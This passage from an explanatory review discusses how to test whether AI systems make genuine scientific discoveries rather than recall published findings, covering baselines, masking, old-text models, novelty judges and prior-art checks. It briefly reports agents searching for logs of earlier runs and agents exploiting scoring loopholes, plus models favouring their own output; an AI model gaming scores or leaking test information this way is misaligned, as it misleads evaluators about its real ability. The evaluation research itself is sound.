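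In the pair-judging task, where only the distractors changed, every model did worse with wrong pairs drawn from the same sub-discipline than with wrong pairs drawn from different disciplines. Llama 3.3 had the highest score without worked examples on the different-discipline set, with a macro-F1 of 0.81. This measure gives valid and invalid pairs equal weight. On the same-sub-discipline set, Llama 3.3 fell to 0.41, and GPT-4o mini led with 0.59. But two papers from one sub-discipline can make a good project, and the answer key marks such pairs wrong only because the result would not be interdisciplinary. The drop may therefore mean that the models were judging whether an idea would work instead of whether it crossed fields.

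An evaluator can include distractors at several distances from the right answer and report how often each kind ranks above it. Experts then need to read only the distractors that strong systems rank above the right answer. These rankings should come from several systems, because an answer key corrected using one system's output will favour that system.

### Three baselines

Good distractors still leave shortcuts, and an evaluator can measure them with three baselines:

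1. **Popularity alone.** Rank the candidates by how many papers mention them and ignore the question.
2. **Text similarity alone.** Rank them by how closely their wording matches the question.
3. **The model with the evidence removed.** Give the model the candidates' names without the documents about them.

If the popularity baseline scores close to the system, the system may be relying on popularity, or it may be judging well on a test whose right answers are popular. Replacing the distractors with ones as popular as the right answers shows which. This needs only a rough count of mentions, so it is often easier than using a popularity-weighted measure.

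A text-similarity baseline is just as easy to run. Rashid and Kellis (2026) tried one on two search tests in *Retrieved but not ranked*. In the first, a system had to find a competition mathematics problem equivalent to a reworded one. In the second, it had to find records of simulated household tasks that followed the same procedure with different objects. An embedding model, which compares texts as lists of numbers, chose ten candidates. The baseline then sorted them by shared words, spelling differences and length.

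This made the mathematics results worse or left them unchanged. In the household test, it recovered 26–36% of the cases in which a right answer was in the top ten but not first. The results differ because the right answers in the mathematics test were disguised and near-copies of the question were planted as distractors, so similar wording pointed to the wrong answer. A poor score for text similarity therefore doesn't prove that a test has no shortcut, because a system could do well by avoiding similar wording. The evaluator should also try the baseline in reverse.

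Rashid and Kellis also calculated how often a random choice would succeed. For the household queries, an average of 51 of the 336 records counted as right, so a random choice would have succeeded 15.3% of the time. One embedding model put a right answer first in 17.8% of these queries, only 2.5 percentage points above chance.

### Removing the evidence

In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) used the third baseline to test whether models use the evidence they receive. They combined three biochemical databases into a knowledge graph and selected 550 paths through it. Each path leads from an enzyme-related starting point, through several biochemical steps, to a rare disease. Six models each wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four conditions, for a total of 13,200.

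Language-model judges scored every hypothesis on five criteria, worth up to five points each. One criterion was whether the strength of the claims matched the evidence. Three experts also rated 55 of the paths on this criterion, without knowing which condition had produced each hypothesis.

| Information given to the model | Total score (5–25) | Match with evidence, model judges (1–5) | Match with evidence, experts (1–5) |
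|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point only | 12.43 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Full path, with instructions to find the key step | 15.14 | 2.81 | 3.48 |
| Full path, with instructions to weigh the steps first | 14.96 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| Starting point and disease only | 16.68 | 2.58 | 2.11 |

Models received the highest total quality rating when they saw only the two endpoints, and this held for five of the six models individually. A high quality rating is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the documents it was given. All three experts agreed that the endpoint-only hypotheses contained speculative leaps on 50 of the 55 paths.

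To get the high scores, the models likely built plausible stories from what they knew about the enzyme and the disease separately, rather than simply recalling a link between the two. For 94.5% of the paths, the researchers found no paper in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, that mentioned both endpoints. Nobody tested whether the stories were true.

The full paths may also have lowered the total for reasons unrelated to memory. Experts classified only about 40% of them as directly supported at every step. The others had at least one ambiguous step, often through a loosely related disease, so the evidence could be misleading. A path also restricts what a model can propose, which may be why novelty scores were lower when one was provided.

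The low scores in the starting-point condition mean little, because the models could not know which of 366 diseases the researchers had in mind. But the models repeatedly chose common conditions such as fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes, which suggests that popularity influenced their choices.

Okonkwo and colleagues then shuffled the middle steps of 518 paths and kept the endpoints and instructions the same. The match with evidence fell from 2.81 to 2.01 under the first set of instructions and from 2.73 to 2.13 under the second. These drops show that the order of the steps affected what the models wrote. They are weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a model that only paraphrased each path would also produce worse hypotheses from a shuffled one.

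An evaluator could treat the Raynaud's list the same way, by having the model rank the supplements from their names alone, then with the right papers, and then with the papers swapped between supplements. If the algal extract keeps its rank after the evaluator gives its papers to zinc, the model is ignoring the papers.

### Rewritten equations and invented worlds

Other controls make recall less useful to test whether the score drops. A drop can have several causes, so each control needs its own comparison.

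*LLM-SRBench* (2025) does this for equations. A system receives a short description of some variables and a table of numbers, and must find the formula that connects them. In 111 of the 239 problems, the answer is a known formula in an unfamiliar form. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the procedure: choose one of the formula's inputs, make it the new output and solve for it. A physics student knows the period of a pendulum as

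T = 2π √(L / g)

where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. Solving for the length gives

L = g T² / (4π²)

which states the same law but is much rarer in textbooks. The other 128 problems combine known scientific terms with invented ones.

If a system finds the textbook form of a formula but not the rewritten one, it may have been recalling the textbook version. But some rewritten formulas are longer or harder to fit to the numbers. An evaluator can check for this by running both forms through a conventional equation-fitting program, which has no textbook formulas to recall. If the program's score falls by as much, the rewritten form is simply harder. A system that does well on the rewritten form may still be recalling the original and rearranging it.

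The best system in the original experiments solved 31% of the problems. Systems have improved since 2025, and that figure doesn't measure recall, because it includes no comparison with the familiar forms.

In an invented world, a model has no textbook answer to retrieve. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe a test of this kind at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. An AI agent has up to 24 hours to run experiments with virtual instruments and submit a theory.

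GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three rules in any of the other worlds. The chemistry result is hard to explain as recall, and it counts against the view that models can only repeat what they have read.

Rowstron and Chadha's scoring is generous. They ran each model three times per world and kept the best run, so a model that solves a world in a third of its runs would appear to solve it 70% of the time. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong rules, so a model can raise its score by proposing many rules.

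Leaks are possible even in an invented world. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts, so the researchers had to isolate each run. They also keep the rules secret so that future models cannot learn them from published descriptions, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the rules resemble those of an existing game or simulation.

A low score could mean that a model depends on remembered science, but it could also mean that knowledge of real science misled it, that it designed poor experiments, or that it lost information when it summarised its notes. A version of each world with real laws and the same instruments would show how much familiar science helps. The test still could not measure retrieval bias directly, because an invented world has no documented findings for the model to prefer.

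### Masked names and unpublished measurements

For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Paris company Altrove made eight oxides by heating mixed powders in a furnace. They tried the same 30 sets of conditions on each oxide, for a total of 240 experiments, measured the purity of the products, and kept most of the results private. They then gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of recipes for the same material and asked which would give the purer product. It chose correctly 72% of the time.

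Three of the materials had never appeared in print, so the model could not have read a recipe for them. Four were known, and the researchers left one ambiguous material out of this comparison. The model was right 78% of the time on known materials and 62% on new ones. This gap looks like the effect of recall, but the researchers also tested that explanation by removing information from the recipes.

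Hiding the names of the material and its ingredients lowered overall accuracy by only four points, to 68%, while hiding the temperatures lowered it by about 14 points. The model seems to have relied mostly on a general rule that hotter is better, since it chose the hotter recipe in 72% of the pairs that differed in peak temperature. The rule worked well for the known materials but poorly, on average, for the new ones. It could therefore explain the gap between the two groups even if the model recalled no published recipes.

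Hiding the names widened the gap slightly, to 75% against 53%. If the model had remembered particular recipes, the gap should have narrowed. This is fairly strong evidence against recall as the main cause, but the comparison is very small. There are only 35 ways to divide seven materials into groups of four and three, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of about 0.06, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

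A drop in accuracy after masking names doesn't necessarily show recall either. For one unpublished material, higher temperatures reduced purity. The model's accuracy was 62% with the names and about 25% without them. Its training data could not have included a recipe for this material, so the names must have let it apply general chemical knowledge. Masking prevents the model from using that knowledge as well as from recalling a specific result. Likewise, if an evaluator replaced "fish oil" with "supplement A", the model could no longer reason about what fish oil contains.

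Van Tilborg and colleagues also tried a rule that ranked recipes mainly by peak temperature. In a simulated search for good recipes, the rule ordered them about as well as the model did, scoring 0.72 against the model's 0.74, where a random order scores about 0.5. On the material that needed low temperatures, the rule scored 0.22 and the model 0.67. An average over all the materials would have hidden the one case in which the model's knowledge of chemistry clearly helped.

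### Checking where the test items come from

An evaluator can also look for recall without changing the questions by comparing items from famous and obscure sources. Rashid and Kellis did this after three language models had reordered the top ten results in their mathematics test. They split the 500 problems into 57 from well-known competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 443 others.

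Reordering helped the famous problems more in all six combinations of language model and embedding model. The difference was clear in only one combination, where it was 19.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 33.2). In the other five, it ranged from 1.4 to 8.1 points, and each interval included zero. Rashid and Kellis conclude that memory accounts for part of the improvement.

Famous problems may differ in other ways, such as being more clearly written. The one clear result also came from a Gemini language model working with a Gemini embedding model, on questions that another Gemini model had reworded. That wording may have been easier for the language model to process. In a test of supplements, the evaluator could label each finding by the prominence of its source and compare findings backed by similar evidence. A recall audit can then test whether the model recalls findings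 from prominent sources better.

### Removing a result from the model

Masking hides a name but leaves the model's memory intact. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing the memory itself. The evaluator picks a result, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and uses "unlearning" methods to erase it from the model's weights. The evaluator must also erase paraphrases of the result and the intermediate steps and chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model then tries to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or a hidden set of software tests verifies the answer.

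This is a proposal without an experiment, and current methods for erasing facts may not be good enough. Models can often reconstruct an erased fact in another way, and a little retraining can bring it back. Yang would therefore test for leaks with paraphrases and multi-step questions, and check that the model keeps its unrelated abilities.

Deciding what to erase is also hard. To remove the fish-oil finding, an evaluator would delete the trial and every article about it. But the separate findings on blood viscosity that Swanson combined are also supporting facts, and the model can combine them too if they remain. Erasing them would leave the model with nothing to combine, so we would learn little from its failure about its ability to discover. One solution is to erase them and then supply them in the question.

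The model could also fail because the erasure damaged it more generally. To check, the evaluator could erase a similar amount of unrelated material from a second copy and give it the same task. If that copy also fails, the missing finding probably isn't the reason.

### Models trained only on old text

A model that was never trained on a result does not need to be told to ignore it. Telling a current model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), so several groups have trained new models entirely on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has seven billion parameters. The training text for a smaller model, *GPT-1905*, ends just before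 Einstein published special relativity.

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date would allow a real test of rediscovery. Levine and colleagues suggest asking whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. Success would be strong evidence of discovery if the training data contained no text from after the cutoff.

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Libraries misdate documents, and modern editors add introductions to old books. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War got into Talkie. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas, because developers often use a current model to judge its answers. Luo and colleagues restricted the training answers for TypewriterLM almost entirely to words from the historical passages on which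 those answers were based.

Luo and colleagues also measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1913, but stayed fairly flat for a modern model. This average cannot show whether a particular discovery leaked, but they have released their training text, so an evaluator can search it for the answer, which is impossible with most current models.

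A failure by a model trained on old text is harder to interpret, because these models are weak. On easier school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either. A model that struggles with school science would probably miss a great discovery whether or not recall matters.

Levine and colleagues therefore trained a modern twin of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge. Scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. In separate experiments, models learned from scanned text only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions, and about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning of the scanned text. Talkie can therefore score lower than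 its twin because of poor text as well as missing knowledge.

The Raynaud's question would need a model whose training data ends in 1985. Luo and colleagues list models with cutoffs up to 1963 or from 2000 onwards, but none in between. A 1985 model would have much more text to learn from than talkie did, but the evaluator would still have to show that it could follow a two-step argument, for example by giving it pairs of facts whose connection was already in print by 1985. If the model could not connect those, the evaluator could learn nothing about discovery from its failure to suggest fish oil.

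## Scoring ideas that the model writes freely

Every test described so far supplies either a list of candidates or a question with a known answer. But a model used as a research assistant usually writes hypotheses in its own words, so there is no fixed list in which to rank the right one. An evaluator can compare the model's ideas with papers that appeared after its training ended, or ask a person or another model, called a novelty judge, to decide whether each idea is new.

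Suppose an assistant suggests the algal extract for Raynaud's disease, and a team publishes a successful trial of it a year later. A comparison with later papers counts this as a success, whatever anyone thought of the idea beforehand. But the comparison misses a treatment that would work if nobody publishes on it, and it counts a published idea as a success even if the idea later turns out to be wrong. A novelty judge can recognise the unpublished treatment as new, but can't tell whether it works and may miss an old paper that proposed the same thing.

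### Putting a price on hints

A model rarely writes the exact idea of a particular future paper. If the chance is one in a billion, an evaluator would need about a billion attempts to see it once. Priced Guidance, the method for which Wen and colleagues ran their recall audit, instead measures how much help the model needs.

The model under test asks multiple-choice questions about the target idea and gives every possible answer a probability. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the target paper and picks the answers. If the first model gave the chosen answer probability p, it pays

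cost = −log₂ p

in bits. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model first asks which field the idea belongs to, and gives 0.45 to language processing, 0.30 to computer vision and 0.25 to robotics. The guide picks computer vision, which costs 1.74 bits. An answer that the model considered certain would have been free, and one with a chance of one in a thousand would have cost about 10 bits. After three answers costing 7.38 bits in total, the model proposes the right idea.

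This score of 7.38 bits sets a lower limit on how often the model would reach the idea without help. If the model asked itself the same questions and drew each answer at random from its own probabilities, its chance of drawing the same three answers would be the product of their probabilities, 2^(−7.38), or about 0.6%. Its chance of reaching the idea is at least this high, because other answers might lead to the same idea.

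A third model judges whether the final idea matches the target, and an uncertain match costs extra. If the judge accepts the idea in two evaluations out of three, the cost rises by −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. The total cost K varies from run to run, so the theorem uses averages:

P(success without help) ≥ E[2^(−K)] ≥ 2^(−E[K])

If a run takes K bits in expectation, the success probability is therefore at least 2^(−K). The last step can make the bound much looser. If half of the runs take 5 bits and half take 15, the expected number is 10 bits and the final bound is about 0.1%, whereas the middle expression gives 1.6%.

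An idea matched one of the 87 test papers if it included the paper's central object and its defining mechanism. Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits to produce a match, with a median of 69.9, and the medians for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were less than two bits higher. The models differed more on the harder papers. Fable 5.1 needed 104.3 bits to cover 80% of the papers, and Opus 5 needed 141.3.

An ensemble that picks one of these three models at random had a median of only 55.8 bits. On any paper, the ensemble's score is at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, higher than the best model's, so the ensemble gains when different models do best on different papers. Part of the gain may come from having more runs, since combining two runs of Opus 5 lowered its median from 72.4 to 70.2 bits on the development papers.

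A figure of 69.9 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in 10²¹, but Wen and colleagues warn against concluding that the model will never have a publishable idea. The bound concerns one particular paper, and the number of bits need not fall much before a model can produce good ideas on its own. Any given page of prose is also extremely improbable, yet models write good pages all the time because there are so many possible good pages. For the same reason, we can't name a number of bits below which a model becomes able to do research.

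The breakdown of the bits is more informative about retrieval bias. Opus 5 needed an average of 72.2 bits for each of the 74 papers it matched, including 43.7 bits to find missing keywords. In about a fifth of the keyword selections, the model's suggestions did not include the right phrase, and it needed the first two letters as a hint. Those selections accounted for 45% of the keyword bits. The model then supplied the phrase itself, so it had learned the concept but gave it a low probability in that context. We would expect this from a model biased towards familiar combinations, although most of the combinations that a model rates as unlikely deserve a low probability.

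An evaluator could extend the method by comparing how many bits the guide uses to lead the model to documented and held-out findings of similar merit. If the guide used 10 bits for fish oil and 25 for the algal extract, the lower limits on their probabilities would differ by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The comparison would only be suggestive, because the guide might have used more bits than necessary to reach the extract.

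A match can also be fairly loose. One target paper describes a shared library of skills for AI agents. Fable 5 identified the field after 11.9 bits and reached the idea of a reusable skill library by 32.8 bits. The judge accepted its proposal at 64.1 bits, once the proposal included a structured catalogue of the skills. The proposal never included the paper's method of building skills automatically from online code. Wen and colleagues also noticed vague phrasing in some proposals, which could help an idea pass.

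Finally, the method measures whether a model can generate an idea at least once in many attempts. Wen and colleagues point out that this differs from knowing which ideas are true. A model could suggest the algal extract within a few attempts and still rank it below fish oil every time.

### Solving the problem in another way

A model that misses the published idea may still have solved the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) scored whether models solved the problem separately from whether they found the published idea. They turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, into problem statements that left out the solutions. Models with earlier training cutoffs then proposed solutions from parametric memory alone and revised them in response to criticism from language models.

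A judge model counted a solution as successful if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for being feasible and complete. The models succeeded on over 70% of the problems but strictly matched the published solution less than 19% of the time. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the models tested, so it sometimes graded its own solutions.

The researchers therefore asked 20 experts, who didn't know which solutions were AI-generated, to compare AI solutions with published ones for problems from ICLR 2026. When the experts had a preference, they chose the AI solution 73.5% of the time for solving the problem and 65.2% of the time for originality. The solutions did not clearly differ in feasibility. These are opinions about written plans, and an untried plan can look better than one whose weaknesses are known.

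Mishra and colleagues interpret the low matching rate as evidence of problem-solving instead of recall, but it is only evidence against recall of the published solution. If the target were the algal extract and the model answered "fish oil", it would have solved the problem and missed the published answer, but still repeated a documented finding. An evaluator would need to search the literature for the unmatched solutions to rule out this kind of recall. The models also did well with familiar methods and failed when a solution required an analogy from another field, which is consistent with a preference for documented links.

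Evaluators can also compare results instead of text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to discover a machine-learning technique as effective as one in a recent paper they have not seen. The agents can use a different technique and still score well. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. Comparing results avoids the problem of loose matches and shows whether an idea works. However, the test covers only one paper so far, and a performance score cannot show whether the technique is new.

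### Old ideas that look new

Novelty judges are useful for ideas that match no later paper, but they misjudge both novel and unoriginal ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges, using submissions to ICLR 2026. The novel ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area. Most reviewers had praised their originality and none had disputed it. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was given only the name of a research area and one attempt.

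When the judges saw one human-written idea at a time, their macro-F1 scores ranged from 60.7 to 80.5 out of 100, although these groups should be easy to tell apart. Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. One version of GPT-5.4's prompt included the statement that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. Without that statement, the model changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included an AI-written idea, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points.

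The labels for the AI-written ideas rest on the assumption that a quick attempt by an older model is less novel than a top paper. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs and agreed every time. The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

One remedy is to show the judge related papers. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied five abstracts for each idea, which helped some judges by up to 16 points but did not help others. They then read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rightly described an idea as a broad combination of known components. After it was given five abstracts that did not cover the whole idea, its verdict was that the idea seemed novel "relative to the provided related work".

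The abstracts could also make a new idea look old. Another judge first agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After seeing papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. A judge could have dismissed Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis in 1986 for the same reason, since it also joined separate findings.

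Ten hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how common either mistake is, but they show why a small set of search results is weak evidence of novelty. More searching was not enough to fix the problem. A newer model with unlimited web search scored 78, which was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts.

### New ideas that look old

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, studied the opposite mistake with 40 research questions from papers accepted by the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. None of the papers had a public version before July 2026. Each model searched earlier papers and then replied to a researcher who asked whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, the same model received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no.

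| Model | Answered "no" when asked directly | Said plainly in its ordinary reply that the question was open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |

The models could usually identify the question as open, but they wrote as if earlier work had answered most of it. When a paper that answered a question was available, the models plainly identified that question as answered in 88–100% of replies.

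The ordinary replies also exaggerated what the cited papers had done. Across the 40 questions, they contained 43 claims that a paper had answered the question or come close. A separate check found 34 of these claims wrong, and the models themselves rejected 31 of the 34 when they examined the papers one at a time. Language models did all of this checking, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Zyskind corrected most of the problem with a template that puts the model's yes-or-no judgement first, followed by an explanation of what the closest paper leaves unanswered. The template raised GPT-6 Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Simply asking the models to begin with their judgement did much less, raising the average across all six from 52% to 63% when they had the same papers.

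The wording of the prompt matters too. In another test, Zyskind gave models 40 research questions that a paper had answered and 40 modified versions that no known paper had. The models estimated the probability that someone had studied each question, and these estimates separated the two groups fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84. When the models graded novelty from 1 to 5 instead, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. An evaluator should therefore ask whether anyone has studied an idea before asking how large a step it is.

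This also helps explain why Zyskind's models judged so much better than those in the ICLR study. They were newer, but their task was also easier, because whether anyone has studied an exact question is a narrower question than whether an idea is original enough for a leading conference.

Judges should be tested on held-out ideas, just like the systems they assess. Zyskind also tested models on RINoBench, a set of ideas from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions with reviewers' novelty grades. The models labeled 58% of the most novel ideas as already studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. This may be because a judge trained on a paper can mistake its idea for an old one, even if the idea was original when submitted. In a recognition check, the models appeared to recognize the papers behind 72% of the top-rated ideas and 33% of the bottom-rated ones.

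The same problem could affect *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' comments on novelty with those of human reviewers for 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference and concluded that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. One of its measures compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments, so a model could score full marks while praising and criticising the wrong things. Catching this requires a second measure, which checks whether the model raises the same points as the reviewers.

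### What scientists preferred

Human experts avoid some of these mistakes, but they have preferences of their own. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses about the puzzles in their own papers. The 26 models were given each puzzle and its background but not the scientists' own hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 remained after the researchers removed careless responses, leaving 25,139 sets of ratings. Each set covered a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

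Models that answer without a separate reasoning stage tended to propose similar hypotheses to one another. Reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses, with no significant difference in variety from the authors' own, so a narrow range of ideas is not inevitable. But the researchers measured variety by the distance between texts, so a list can score as varied even if every idea in it is a documented finding.

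The scientists cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. In a statistical model of their willingness to pursue an idea, probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and considered these more probable and feasible but less novel.

Scientists can reasonably prefer familiar and probable ideas when choosing a project, since a failed experiment can waste years. But if an evaluator testing for retrieval bias asked them only which ideas they would pursue, a system that offered such ideas would tend to win, and the test would reward the tendency it was meant to detect.

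Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with theirs on any dimension tested, so the two sets of ratings shared at most about 12% of their variation. The models gave nearly everything a fairly good mark, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1. The survey contains no expert ratings that support this preference.

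Experts disagree with each other, so a judge model can't be expected to match them perfectly. In a separate collection of conference reviews, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers preferred the same paper in 61% of pairs. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings correctly predicted, 69% of the time, which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would consider more novel. Training on expert ratings can help, but the model also learns the field's current tastes.

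The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Some of their reluctance may therefore have been a reaction to the source, which is a good reason to hide the source from raters.

### How often agents produce something new

In early 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi had annotators check research documents written by a language model for plagiarism. *AI hypotheses lag human* (2025), a news article, describes what appears to be the same study. Of 50 AI hypotheses, evaluators judged a third to be plagiarised and another third to borrow partly from earlier work. Only two were mostly novel, and none completely. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the study is useful mainly as an early warning that ideas can look original until someone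 searches for their source.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions by AI agents to practical machine-learning research tasks, taking the best of three attempts by each model at each task. After a manual review, only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel. Most combined established techniques, and agents that departed from them were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a valid new approach. But the agents were scored on performance and weren't asked to be original, and a known method is often the surest way to perform well. The result may not apply to more open-ended research.

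*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November 2026 results. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which fits the inflated novelty ratings AI judges gave to AI hypotheses, so a system should not be the only judge of its own ideas.

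The same agents can look almost as original as people or far less original, depending on the measure. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers over twelve weeks. Two Gemini models compared 202 of these papers with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and only 0.39 points lower for novelty.

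The researchers then looked more closely at continual learning, which aims to teach a model new things without it forgetting old ones. They compared 125 agent papers with 166 human papers from leading conferences and found that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise reported that the agents introduced far fewer novel concepts.

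Some of the difference comes from the choice of human papers. Leading conferences select for originality, while preprints include plenty of routine work. The Gemini judges may also have given most papers similar marks, as the automated judges did in the survey of scientists. Counting specific contributions gives a clearer result than a general novelty score, because a reader can check whether each paper introduced something new.

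### A scoring protocol

An evaluator can reduce these problems by using people as the final judges and giving them better evidence:

1. Collect ideas from the system and from people working on the same problem. Add a few known ideas to see whether the judges catch them.
2. Put every idea in the same format, and remove experimental results that only the human ideas could have.
3. Run a prior-art check, a search for earlier work that already contains the idea. Record the closest paper and what it leaves out.
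4. Give the ideas in random order to at least two experts, who work separately and do not know who or what wrote each one.
5. Have the experts score novelty, validity and usefulness separately.
6. Report the three scores separately, along with how often the experts agreed.

The prior-art check comes before the rating because an expert who has already called an idea original may be reluctant to change the score. The experts should also see the closest papers instead of a model's summary, since the models in Zyskind's study often exaggerated the overlap. An expert who recognises a published idea should say so, because they are no longer judging it blind.

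Validity is how likely the idea is to be correct. Experts can only estimate this from a written proposal, so the evaluator should replace the estimate with a test where one is practical. In the study of 936 agents, an editor turned 276 criticisms by AI referees into scripts and ran them on the original data. A paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and by 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' severity ratings were therefore a poor substitute for running the code.

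Usefulness means how much the idea would help if it were correct. This depends on the user, so the evaluator should tell the experts whether they are scoring for a clinician, a laboratory or someone else.

Expert time limits the size of the test. The professor who checked 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues took about five hours, or ten minutes a pair. At that rate, three experts who each checked 100 pairs would need 50 hours in total. If that is too long, the experts could rate only the system's top ideas and a random sample of the rest.

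The table gives hypothetical scores from 1 to 5 for three treatments for Raynaud's disease. Usefulness here means the benefit to patients if the treatment works.

| Idea | Novelty | Validity | Usefulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Algal extract | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Sleeping with the bed facing north | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |

The average is the same for a treatment with a published trial and one that almost certainly does nothing. With separate scores, a clinician can sort by validity and choose fish oil. A scientist looking for something new to test can require a score of at least 3 for both novelty and validity, which leaves only the algal extract.

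## Checking whether a claimed discovery was already known

The algal extract's high novelty score is justified only if nobody has already proposed the extract for Raynaud's disease. An expert who rates a hundred ideas can spend only a few minutes checking each one. Before a company or laboratory announces that an AI system has made a discovery, it should complete a much more thorough prior-art check.

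### How to run the check

The check has five steps:

1. State exactly which part of the result is new.
2. List what the system received and what it could search.
3. Look for the same result under other names.
4. Ask specialists whether they know of unpublished work.
5. Decide whether the system repeated a published finding, combined several, or went beyond the literature.

One announcement often contains several claims. "An assistant has discovered that an algal extract treats Raynaud's disease" could mean that the extract makes blood less viscous, which the papers on animal feed already report, or that it helps patients, which nobody has published. The announcement also implies that the idea came from the assistant and not from the person who typed the question. The evaluator should write down the claim to check before searching, to avoid the temptation to narrow it whenever an earlier paper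 turns up.

The list of what the system received should cover the prompt, attachments, search tools, training cutoff and any advice people gave during the run. It should also include why someone chose the question, because the question itself can give the assistant part of the answer, as when a scientist asks about algae after hearing a rumour at a conference.

A search for "algal extract" and "Raynaud's" would miss a patent that uses the alga's Latin name, or a paper that calls the attacks "digital vasospasm". The evaluator should try synonyms, older terms and the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, and should search patents, theses, trial registries and archived web pages as well as journals. Specialists may know of unpublished work, although they may not want to reveal their own. The evaluator can show them the result in confidence and ask whether they have seen it before.

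Even a good search leaves some doubt. Let e be the probability, before the search, that an earlier source exists, and let s be the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the result was already known is

e(1 − s) / (1 − es)

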